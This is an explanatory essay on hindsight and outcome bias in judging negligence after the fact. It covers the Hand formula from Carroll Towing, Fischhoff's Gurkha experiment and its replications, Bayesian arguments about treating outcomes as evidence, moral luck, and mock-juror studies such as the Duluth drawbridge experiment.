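# Hindsight and outcome bias in after-the-fact judgments of conduct

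## How the law says conduct should be judged, and how known outcomes interfere

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event to have been more likely, or easier to foresee, because one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater has the same information about the risks that the decision maker had. Both matter to courts, which nearly always judge conduct after the fact. A doctor sends a patient home and the patient dies, or a city leaves a bridge unattended and the river floods. Someone who knows the outcome then has to decide whether the doctor or the city acted reasonably before anyone knew it. People who evaluate AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) face a similar problem when they score a run by its final result.

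Lawyers call the point of view before anyone knew the outcome *ex ante* and the point of view afterward *ex post*.

### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, given what that person could have known at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, list four things that a plaintiff (the person suing) must prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered damage, and the breach caused the damage. For example, a driver owes care to other people on the road and breaches that duty by texting at the wheel. The texting must then cause a crash that injures the plaintiff or damages their property. Some textbooks, including Open Casebook's *VI. Negligence*, count five elements, usually by splitting causation in two.

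Jurors should use everything they have learned since the event to decide whether there was a crash and whether the texting caused it, because these are questions about what actually happened. But they must decide breach on what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the injury. This is awkward, Kamin and Rachlinski point out, because jurors always decide after an injury; without one there would be no trial. In effect, they must disregard the fact that the defendant's precautions failed.

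### The Hand formula

The best-known answer in American law to how much care is reasonable comes from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a federal appeal decided by the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines carelessly, and the whole string broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

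Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

or in words, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Hand put no numbers into it. He pointed to the short January days, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges in and out, and concluded that it was fair to expect a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. All of those facts were there to see on the morning of the accident, which is how the reasoning ought to run. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand actually used differs somewhat from the one that modern law-and-economics theorists use. The plain inequality is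 still the version behind the instructions that Kamin and Rachlinski gave their mock jurors, who had to judge a city over a flood at a drawbridge.

Suppose a warehouse owner can pay $100 to clear a drain. If she doesn't, there is a 1% chance that water will get into the shop next door and spoil $5,000 worth of stock. The expected loss is 1% of $5,000, or $50. That is less than the $100 cost of clearing the drain, so leaving it alone is reasonable under the formula.

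After the flood, a judge looks back at the drain and sincerely puts the earlier chance at 3%. The expected loss is now $150, which is more than the $100 precaution, so the owner is negligent even though she has done nothing different. The judge has applied the right test and done the arithmetic correctly, and the result changed only because the estimate of P rose.

The verdict changes once the estimated probability of a flood exceeds B divided by L, here 2%, so an overestimate of little more than one percentage point is enough to change it. If a hundred owners with identical drains all decide not to pay, all hundred decisions are reasonable. On average one of those owners has a flood, and a court will examine only her decision.

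### Fischhoff's experiment on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff started the research on hindsight bias with a 1975 experiment, which a medical journal later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He had students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal and offered four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which ending had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then gave a probability for each ending, and the four had to add up to 100%.

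Among English-speaking students, those who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Those who read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the study, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who read an ending rated it more likely than people who read none, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8.

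The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In the Hebrew version, students who read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. The same thing could happen with an old maintenance memo about a drain.

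A shift like this need not be a mistake, since an ending can teach a reader something about the situation. Fischhoff's two follow-up experiments therefore matter more for courts. In one, he told students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported endings 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who really hadn't known. In the other, he asked students to guess the answers of *other* students who had not known the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Jurors have a very similar task when they must judge how things looked to a defendant who did not know the outcome.

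Fischhoff also expressed the shift in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Reporting an ending multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96 on average, with a range of 1.2 to 3.5. In the warehouse example, the average multiplier raises a 1% chance to about 1.9% and the expected loss to $97, so the owner narrowly avoids liability. The largest multiplier raises the chance to 3.4% and the expected loss to $171, which makes her liable. The multiplier also tended to be larger for less likely endings, which would hurt defendants because most accidents are unlikely. However, the least likely ending in Fischhoff's materials started at 6.3%, so applying these multipliers to a 1% chance is guesswork.

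The 1975 study has held up less well than its fame would suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat it and two failed ones. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations) in Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the outcome. In one of the failed attempts, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory pooling of all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Both failed attempts paired the replication with questions about depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent of each other.

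The Gurkha study alone is not enough to support a claim about juries. The wider case rests on later studies that used other materials. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own look back, reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. He picked studies he especially likes, so the selection is not neutral, and only experiments on legal judgments can establish how large the effect is in them.

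Researchers now split hindsight bias into three parts. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe them as a distorted memory of one's own earlier prediction, a feeling that the outcome was inevitable, and a feeling that one could have foreseen it. The parts can occur separately. Jurors normally made no prediction before the accident, so they have none to misremember. The other two parts can still affect them, because they must judge how probable the harm was and whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

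### Two biases that can occur apart

Fischhoff's students gave only probabilities and relevance ratings. They didn't rate decisions or blame anyone, so his study measured hindsight bias, not outcome bias. The two are easy to confuse because in ordinary life they usually shift judgments in the same direction.

Suppose a surgeon decides on a heart operation that kills 8% of the people who have it, and the patient dies. One reviewer has no record of the risk and, because he knows about the death, estimates it at 20%. This is hindsight bias, and it may be his only error. If he would condemn any operation with a 20% death rate, whether or not the patient survived, he is applying a sound standard to a wrong estimate. A second reviewer has the 8% figure in writing and accepts it, but still rates the decision as worse than she would have if the patient had lived. This is outcome bias, because the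 death changed her judgment of the decision without changing her estimate of the risk.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found the second reviewer's pattern among students who could see the 8% figure. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a repeat of that experiment with 692 people. Baron and Hershey related the two biases by describing two ways a known outcome can affect how people judge a decision. The outcome can raise the judged probability of harm, which makes the decision look worse. It can also make the decision look worse directly.

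*Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) examined whether hindsight bias and outcome bias operate separately outside a laboratory. Shortly after the 2012 Games, 282 people in Britain and Germany were asked how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable the result had been, and how good the 2005 decision to award the Games to London was. People who thought the Games had gone well also thought better of the decision (the correlation was 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German one). Foreseeability had a weaker, separate effect on ratings of the decision, and there was no significant evidence that it explained the link between those ratings and the Games' perceived success. The two biases therefore looked independent in this survey. But the study did not vary the outcome, and a person who simply likes London might rate both the Games and the decision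 highly.

In the Hand formula, hindsight bias distorts the reviewer's estimate of P, and a trustworthy risk estimate made before the accident could correct this. Outcome bias can change the finding even when the reviewer's estimates of P, L and B are unaffected, so the same risk estimate would not correct it.

### Where the law counts outcomes on purpose

None of this makes it wrong for a court to look at how things turned out. A driver who texts for ten miles and hits nobody has been careless, and nobody can sue him for negligence, because there is no damage. If he does hit someone, the award follows the actual loss. (The L in the Hand formula is a different quantity. It is the loss to expect beforehand, and the bill that finally arrived may be much larger or smaller.)

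Causation depends on events in the same way, as the case of the *Anna C* shows. Hand separated the damage from her collision with the tanker from the loss caused by her sinking. The bargee could not have prevented the collision, since the men from the tug would have ignored any protest he made about the lines, so the barge's owner could recover that damage in full. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help, so the Second Circuit left the owner to bear one third of the loss from the sinking and put the other two thirds on the companies behind the tug and its crew. The owner's carelessness was the same throughout, and it was not bias to let his share of each loss depend on what had in fact happened.

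Courts have disagreed about how far this should go. In the English case *Re Polemis*, excerpted in Open Casebook's *XV. Proximate Cause*, one judge held that what a negligent defendant anticipated is irrelevant if the damage resulted directly from the negligence. In 1961 the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from overseas, rejected that rule in the *Wagon Mound* case and made liability for a consequence depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen it. The new rule was in principle more favorable to defendants, but it also created a second point at which hindsight bias can affect a case, because judges must again work out after the fact what someone could have foreseen.

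Criminal law sometimes makes the result of an act count. Suppose two people each shoot at someone with the same intent and aim. One kills the victim, and the other misses because the intended victim bends down to tie a shoe. The first has committed murder and the second attempted murder, which many legal systems punish less. Whether they should is debatable, but a judge who passes the lighter sentence is following the law and has not misjudged what either person knew or intended.

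Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, partly because such a rule may set clearer precedents for others. For this reason, they warn that a 1966 study may not show bias. Its participants held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was worse, but they may have taken the question to be about how much blame or punishment was fitting, which can properly depend on the damage. Researchers who want to know whether a known outcome distorts findings of negligence therefore need to ask about breach separately from what the defendant ought to pay.

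## When a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision

Careless people have more accidents than careful ones, so an accident is some evidence of carelessness. A court may therefore be right to count an accident against the defendant, even on the question of breach. An *outcome effect* is any change in judgment caused by knowing the outcome. Whether the change is an error depends on what the court already knows about the defendant's care and about the risk.

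### When nobody saw how careful the defendant was

Suppose 200 of 1,000 drivers are careless, and careless drivers have an accident 5% of the time and careful drivers 1% of the time. The careless drivers then have 10 accidents, and the 800 careful drivers have 8. Someone who knows only that a driver had an accident should put the chance that she was careless at 10 in 18, or about 56%, up from 20% before the accident. A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so on these numbers the accident alone would meet that standard.

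The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(accident if careless) / P(accident if careful)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 5, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 5 to 4. The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only 10% of drivers were careless, the same accident would raise the probability of carelessness to 36%, and the plaintiff would lose. The plaintiff wins only if more than one driver in six is careless, and hardly any court could say whether the local share is above or below that.

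Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, applies this reasoning to law. American courts often call outcomes irrelevant to whether someone decided well. She thinks they are frequently wrong, because an outcome is relevant whenever it is more likely under one side's account than under the other's. She accepts that jurors won't calculate these probabilities and that hindsight bias is real, but argues that a judge who ignores the outcome altogether may be losing useful information.

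Some outcomes are much better evidence of a bad decision than others. If an adviser promises a safe investment and it loses 2%, the loss is weak evidence against the adviser, while a 99% loss may suggest fraud. But a worse outcome isn't always stronger evidence. Wittlin compares a patient who has a heart attack after surgery with one who has some discomfort from a sponge left in the abdomen. The heart attack is worse, but the sponge is stronger evidence of carelessness, because careful surgeons almost never leave sponges behind, while their patients do sometimes have heart attacks. The legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") applies the same reasoning by letting a jury infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily results from negligence.

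Wittlin argues that an injury is evidence of carelessness even though every negligence suit involves one. The injury can't distinguish a strong suit from a weak one, but it does distinguish the people in court from everyone else. Only some of the drivers who change lanes on a given day are careless, and the share is much larger among those who hit another car while doing it. She would have jurors start with the rate of carelessness in the general population and then take account of the injury. Judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng have argued for starting at even odds, as a matter of fairness to both sides. If jurors started there and then also updated on the accident, they would put the probability that the driver above was careless at 83%. A juror who starts from a hunch that half of all people who get sued were careless would count the accident twice if she then updated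 on it, because her hunch already includes it.

### When the court knows what the defendant did

Suppose the court also has a dashboard recording that shows the driver's speed, her attention to the road and everything else that bears on her care, and that it places her among the 800 careful drivers. Eight of those drivers crashed and 792 did not, but they all drove equally well. The accident counted against her only because she might have been one of the ten careless drivers who crashed, and the recording rules that out. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds that she was careless are now zero, and multiplying them by five leaves them at zero.

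Wittlin makes the same point with roulette. A father puts half of his children's money on black, and his former wife asks a court to remove him as custodian. The bet has a 52.6% chance of losing, whether or not he goes on to win. The court has to decide whether a prudent custodian would take that risk, and the result of the bet is no evidence either way.

This is why the results of the heart-surgery experiment are hard to explain as sensible inference. Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so a death gave them no further evidence of what the surgeon knew.

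Most trials fall between the recording and no evidence at all. The better the direct evidence of care, the less an outcome should add to it, just as a witness who saw a car run a stop sign adds little to a video of it. Wittlin sees a large exception in professional cases, where jurors may know exactly what a doctor did and still not know whether other doctors would have found it acceptable. If acceptable treatment tends to turn out better, a bad result is some evidence that the treatment was unacceptable. But the inference is weak where experts can tell the jury what the profession accepts, and it fails where the dispute is about cost. In her example, one treatment costs $1,000,000 and saves 25% of patients, while another costs $50,000 and saves 15%. Whether one patient lives or dies can't show which treatment strikes the right balance between cost and survival.

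### When nobody knew the risk

A court can also know exactly what the defendant did but be unsure how dangerous it was. For example, a city's engineers might have only short flood records. Their best estimate is a 5% chance of a flood each year, but they think the true figure could plausibly be 2% or 10%. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, a curve that gives a weight to every possible flood rate. Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 1 in 20, or 5%, and is roughly as firm as a belief based on one flood in twenty years. Each new year adds one to the first number if there is a flood and one to the second if there isn't. If the river floods the next year, the belief becomes Beta(2, 19), with a mean of 2 in 21, or about 9.5%.

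One flood has nearly doubled the estimate because the engineers had so little data. With fifty floods in a thousand years of records, the same flood would have raised it only from 5% to about 5.1%.

The city should use the new figure for the river from now on. Suppose a flood does $1 million of damage and a precaution costs $70,000 a year. At 5%, the expected annual loss is $50,000, so under the Hand formula the city can reasonably do without the precaution. At 9.5%, the expected loss is about $95,000, and the city should start paying for it. But the year before, the best available figure was 5%, and more diligence could not have produced the higher figure because it depends on a flood that had not happened yet. A jury that uses 9.5% to judge the old decision has estimated the current risk correctly, but it should have used the 5% figure available at the time.

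A hindsight estimate of the risk does not help the plaintiff even if it is more accurate than a foresight estimate. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, notes that researchers had not tested which kind of estimate is more accurate, and that people may well underestimate risks beforehand. But he says that judging defendants by the hindsight estimate would hold them to a standard that would not have seemed appropriate to a reasonable person in their position.

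The flood would be relevant if the city knew more than the jury does. For example, a toaster manufacturer may have test results showing how often its toasters explode. If the jury hasn't seen those results, an explosion is evidence of what they show. When the dispute is about whether the defendant's own estimate was reasonable, Wittlin requires that the outcome tend to show the estimate was wrong, and that the error tend to show the estimate was unreasonable. The flood meets the first requirement, but it fails the second if any competent engineer with the same records would also have said 5%.

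### Moral luck

Ordinary blame, unlike breach, has no rule against counting outcomes, and philosophers disagree about whether it should depend on them. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* (Levy, 2015) describes two people who drive home drunk, hit a patch of ice and slide into a tree. One does no serious damage, but the other hits and injures a child playing in the snow. They were equally reckless, yet most people want to blame the second driver more. Thomas Nagel called luck in how one's actions turn out "resultant moral luck".

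On one view, the second driver does deserve more blame. Bernard Williams, in his essay *Moral Luck*, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander would feel. We would think less of him if he felt no such regret. What someone has done seems to matter here, as well as what he intended or risked.

Levy thinks the extra blame is an understandable mistake. People blame others for what they wanted, intended and believed would happen, but these states of mind can't be seen directly, and wrongdoers have good reason to lie about them. So, he argues, humans evolved to treat harm as a sign of a bad state of mind, which is useful when little else is known. In the story of the two drivers, though, everyone already knows that their states of mind were the same, and people should rely on that better evidence instead. He concludes that both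 drivers deserve the same blame, based on the harm that was likely rather than the harm that followed. His argument has the same form as the one about the dashboard recording.

Critics answer that if the feeling were only a guess about hidden facts, it should go away once all the facts are known, but it doesn't. People also feel it about themselves, though they know their own intentions. Levy replies that the mechanism is automatic and does not respond to what a person knows. That may be right, but the feeling would also persist if outcomes really did affect what people deserve, so its persistence doesn't show which explanation is correct. Levy calls his account somewhat speculative and admits that if harm makes an agent's state of mind look worse, it should also make the act look more wrong, yet judgments of wrongness depend much less on outcomes than judgments of blame do. He also leaves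 open whether hindsight bias contributes to the feeling, a question that Kneer and Skoczeń have since studied in experiments.

This dispute matters less to negligence law than one might expect. Someone who believes in moral luck can support the rule that only a driver who injures someone has to pay damages, and still agree that the two drivers were equally careful.

### What the inference does to incentives

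Psychologists say that jurors who know the outcome are biased, and Posner and others have replied that much of this apparent bias is correct Bayesian updating. In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, Pelled (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that Posner's side is right and that courts update perfectly, but still concludes that courts should disregard outcomes in most cases, because using them as evidence skews people's decisions about how careful to be.

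Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, an undated preliminary draft, calls this kind of updating "rational hindsight" and illustrates it with two cars. A speed camera records one at 66 miles per hour where the limit is 65. The other has crashed, and an expert estimates from the brake marks and broken glass that it was also going 66. Both methods are equally accurate and could be off by more than a mile per hour. The second driver is more likely to have been speeding, since speed makes crashes harder to avoid. But if courts reason this way, a driver choosing her speed knows that, if she crashes, the court will on average overestimate it.

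In the example of the 1,000 drivers, courts whose only evidence was the accident would find all 18 drivers who crashed to be negligent. They would be right about ten, but the other eight drove carefully. In practice, the rule would be strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it regardless of care.

Whether that is harmful depends on how people respond. Pelled models someone who spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, an accident does harm H, and the law requires the amount x* that keeps the total cost of care and accidents as low as possible. The court measures x with some error. The person's expected cost is

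x + F(x* − x) × p(x) × H

where F(x* − x) is the probability that the court's measurement falls below the standard. The error has two opposite effects. A careless person sometimes escapes liability, which weakens her reason to take care. But every extra bit of care also improves her chances in court, and this gives her a reason to do more than the law wants.

The second effect tends to outweigh the first when precautions don't work very well, because even careful people then have many accidents and stand to lose a lot from a mistaken verdict. Updating on the accident increases the excess spending on care. Suppose that doubling one's care halves the chance of an accident, and that the court's measurement of care can be off by up to half the required amount. Pelled's formulas then imply that people spend about 22% too much on care if the court ignores the accident and about 27% too much if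 it updates.

When precautions work very well but a court makes large errors, people have too little reason to take care, and treating an accident as evidence of negligence helps. Pelled gives the example of an oil refinery with a 0.1% chance of exploding if the company took proper care and a 20% chance if it didn't. Even if the other evidence makes it 90% likely that the company was careful, an explosion raises the probability of negligence to 96%. A company that expects to pay for nearly every explosion has good reason to prevent them. The published article therefore makes an exception for cases where people would otherwise take too little care. It makes another for outcomes that can count for the defendant as well as against. An accident in a negligence suit can count only against the defendant, because drivers who arrive safely aren't sued.

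The model assumes, optimistically, that courts know how error-prone their evidence is, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

### What a real bias would add

If courts overestimate risk by more than Bayes' rule allows, people will take wasteful precautions only under some conditions, though such waste is the usual worry. The warehouse owner, for example, faced a 1% chance of a $5,000 loss if she didn't spend $100 to clear her drain. Even if she knows that a judge will triple the risk in hindsight, she still won't clear it, because paying for the floods costs her only $50 on average. She behaves as she did before, but she is now strictly liable. Peters points out that under an extreme bias, defendants take the sensible amount of care and accept that they will have to pay.

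The result changes if the only option is a cheaper precaution, such as a $25 pump that lowers the chance of a flood from 1% to 0.8%. The pump prevents $10 of expected damage, so it isn't worth buying. The judge who triples the risks thinks it would have prevented $30 and calls the owner negligent for not having one. An owner who expects this judgment buys the pump because it spares her $50 in expected liability, but she wastes $15 because the pump costs that much more than the damage it is expected to prevent.

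Other features of the system favor defendants. Most people injured by negligence never sue. Peters cites a California study from the 1970s in which one in ten negligently injured patients made a claim, and a later New York study that found one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Jurors can also be suspicious of plaintiffs. In a Delaware study, four in five agreed that people are too quick to sue. Peters therefore warns against reforms that remove hindsight bias and change nothing else. When two faults partly cancel out, correcting one can make the overall result worse, which economists call the theory of the second best.

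These figures are decades old, and the two faults offset each other less than the argument requires. If only one flooded neighbor in ten sues, the warehouse owner's expected bill falls from $50 to $5. Hindsight bias can make her more likely to lose those suits, but even if she lost every one, her expected bill would still be only $5. She would then leave the drain blocked even if clearing it cost $30, which is less than the expected damage. The bias also makes careful defendants lose more often, which reduces the legal benefit of being careful.

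## Experiments with mock jurors

To measure how much knowing the outcome changes findings of negligence, researchers need to compare judgments of the same conduct by people who know the outcome and people who don't. Real trials don't allow this comparison, because every jury in a negligence case knows about the injury. Researchers therefore use mock jurors, who read, hear or watch an invented case and give a non-binding verdict. They randomly assign some jurors to a foresight condition, in which the accident hasn't happened, and others to a hindsight condition, in which it has. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their judgments differ by more than chance would produce, something in the two versions of the case caused the difference.

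### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski ran the best-known experiment of this kind with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who each received a half-hour presentation of audio tape and slides.

The foresight version of the tape presented a planning committee in Duluth. The city had built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter and had to decide whether to keep an operator on duty in the months when no boats came through. Without one, ice or loose boats could jam under the lowered bridge and dam the river. The hindsight version presented a trial held after the city had decided against the operator. In the bridge's first winter, an unexpected thaw had driven a loose barge and chunks of ice under it. The water backed up and flooded a bakery, whose owner sued.

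The same actors gave nearly identical testimony in both versions, and it was mixed. A meteorologist testified that the river had crested dangerously 14 times in the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer explained how debris could form a dam, and the head of his own commission attacked him as overzealous. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector claimed there had been four or five in forty years but couldn't recall the occasions.

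The committee chairman or the judge then worked through most of the Hand formula for the students. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The students only had to estimate that chance. The judge told the students who were judging in hindsight to use the information available when the city made its decision.

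Of the 25 students who judged in foresight, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. Of the 26 who judged in hindsight, 15 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

Another 25 students heard the trial with added warnings. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how the events leading up to the accident could have turned out differently. The defense lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had happened, and to think how wasteful it would be to pay someone to sit in a booth all winter. Before the verdict, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of every way the event might have gone differently or not happened at all. Of these students, 14 (56%) still held the city liable.

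Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the students missed the instructions or didn't act on them. In earlier experiments that had reduced the bias, participants had to give reasons why other outcomes could have occurred, whereas these students were only encouraged to imagine some. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed the effect of a fairly effective warning. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a drop in liability findings of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 25. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, calls a different instruction promising.

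The main result is better supported. With the two hindsight groups combined, 57% held the city liable, 33 percentage points more than in the foresight group. The same kind of interval for that difference runs from about 11 to 54 points, so the experiment gives good evidence of an effect but only a rough idea of its size.

### What changed the students' verdicts

The students' probability estimates make it harder to say why the verdicts changed. Estimates were higher in hindsight overall, which is consistent with hindsight bias. But among students who would have hired the operator or who held the city liable, the average was 15.9% in foresight and 17.8% in hindsight. Among those who decided the other way, it was 7.0% in foresight and 6.5% in hindsight. Neither difference was significant, so knowing about the flood had little visible effect on the estimates of people who reached the same decision.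 The answers also clustered on either side of the 10% cutoff, with fourteen students choosing 5% and eleven choosing 15%.

Kamin and Rachlinski think the students decided whether the risk was above or below 10% and then picked a number near the cutoff. But the students may instead have chosen a verdict first and then written down a number to match, in which case the flood could have affected the verdicts through outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that their data arguably can't separate the two explanations.

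If the students did judge the risk first, a small change in their estimates produced a large change in their verdicts. The group averages imply a mean estimate of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight, and the shift had a large effect because the cutoff lay between those two figures. If the operator had cost $300,000 a year, the cutoff would have been 30%, and the same shift would probably have changed few verdicts.

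Some of that rise may have been sensible, since the students in the hindsight group had learned that a barge could break loose in winter. But the judge had told them not to use that knowledge to judge the earlier decision.

Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the change of setting might have caused some of the difference, since people at a hearing estimate a risk, while a trial tends to make them think about blame. They answer that both groups were told to decide on probability alone, and that the hindsight group did give higher probabilities. The higher probabilities are weaker evidence if some students chose the verdict first. They add that potential defendants would face the same problem whatever caused the difference, since they make their decisions in something like the hearing and defend them at a trial.

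Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the plaintiff's burden of proof, under which an undecided juror should find for the city, to keep the two versions parallel. The omission may have exaggerated the effect, but they doubt it explains a gap this large.

### A dangerous patient and a failed railroad

In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, Labine and Labine (1996) gave 297 community residents written cases about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. Under California's *Tarasoff* decision, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect the potential victims. Some residents read that the patient became violent, some that he did not, and some read nothing about the outcome. All of them answered the same questions, so the worry about comparing a hearing with a trial doesn't apply here.

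Residents who read of violence were more likely to find the therapist negligent, and they rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable. The therapist had taken some precautions, such as alerting the police, so the residents had to decide whether those were enough. Because the sample was larger and closer to a jury pool than a group of Stanford students, this experiment is some of the better evidence that the drawbridge result was not peculiar to its participants or format.

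Peters describes two more experiments. In one from 1998, 29% of mock jurors found negligence without hindsight and 57% with it, a gap close to that in the drawbridge case. A warning from the defense lawyer cut the higher figure to 37%. In the other, members of a jury pool in Phoenix rated the work of a company's auditors. Their average rating was 4.91 when they read of no outcome and 2.97 when they read that the company had gone bankrupt, so the effect isn't limited to physical accidents such as floods.

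Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, studied punitive damages rather than ordinary liability. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, not to compensate the plaintiff. Jury-eligible citizens watched a videotaped summary of a case about environmental damage from a railroad accident. A third of them judged in foresight whether the railroad should comply with an order to stop running trains on a stretch of track that had been declared hazardous. The rest learned that an accident had happened and judged whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages.

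Foresight and hindsight judgments differed greatly on almost every measure. The two groups answered different questions, though, so the comparison is less direct than in the therapist experiment. A person could think that the railroad should have obeyed the order and still not want to punish it for running the trains. This difference should make people in hindsight less likely to find against the railroad, so it may have hidden part of the effect. It also makes any single estimate of the effect's size hard to interpret.

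Hastie and colleagues also asked half of the participants to give a verdict as jurors and the other half to give their opinion as citizens. Hindsight effects on liability were slightly smaller among the jurors, so taking on the role seems to help a little, even when nothing is at stake.

### Does worse harm produce harsher verdicts?

In the hindsight condition of the railroad experiment, some participants learned that the accident had caused $240,000 of damage, and others that it had caused $24,000,000. The hundredfold difference had no effect on any measure, which suggests that participants were influenced by the fact that an accident had happened rather than by the amount of damage.

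Other studies suggest the opposite. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes a 2001 experiment in which mock jurors used an injury's severity when deciding liability, although legally it should affect only damages. It adds that judgments of responsibility generally rise with severity. In a 1999 review of the research, Peters called the findings inconsistent but thought most of them linked severe injuries to more fault.

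One possible explanation is that a large sum for environmental damage moves people less than a badly injured person does. Severity can also count against the victim. In an experiment on cases where both sides may have been careless, participants assigned more fault to the plaintiff and lowered the damages as the injuries got worse. Peters attributes this to defensive attribution, a tendency to blame victims to feel safe from the same fate. A severe injury might therefore lead one juror to assign more fault to the defendant and another to assign more to the plaintiff, and an average of their judgments could show no effect.

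### When the outcome helps the defendant

In the cases so far, knowing about a bad outcome hurt the defendant. Lawsuits over police searches allow a test in the other direction, because a search can turn up evidence that makes the officers look right. The legality of a search depends on what the police knew when they began it, not on what they then find.

In *Cognitions, Attitudes and Decision-Making in Search and Seizure Cases*, Casper, Benedict and Kelly (1988) gave 377 undergraduates a case in which someone sued the police for damages over an illegal search. In one version the police found drugs, in another they found nothing, and a third version did not mention the result. In *Juror Decision Making, Attitudes, and the Hindsight Bias*, Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) followed this with an experiment on both students and adults called for jury service. Both groups sympathized more with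 the plaintiff when the search had uncovered nothing than when it had uncovered incriminating evidence. The close match between the two groups is a reason to give more weight to the drawbridge experiment, which used a student sample.

A damages award is an imperfect measure of whether people think a search was legal, because a juror might accept that the police broke the law and still not want to give much money to a drug dealer. But the 1989 experiment also examined how participants arrived at their awards. Statistical models of the answers were consistent with the idea that knowing what the search had found changed how people interpreted the witnesses, which affected the award. General attitudes also appeared to affect awards through the interpretation of testimony. Fischhoff found something similar when his students changed their minds about which facts in a passage were relevant. The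 1989 experiment varied the outcome of the search and not the interpretation of the testimony, so some participants may have picked a side first and interpreted the testimony to suit it.

Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1991 experiment that avoids the problem with damages. Undergraduates read about police searches made without a warrant but with another person's consent, then judged whether each search was legal. Their answers depended heavily on what the police had found.

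### The average effect across studies

Experiments on law are a small part of the research on hindsight bias. Two meta-analyses estimate how large the bias usually is. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment people gave. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies with 252 separate effects and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

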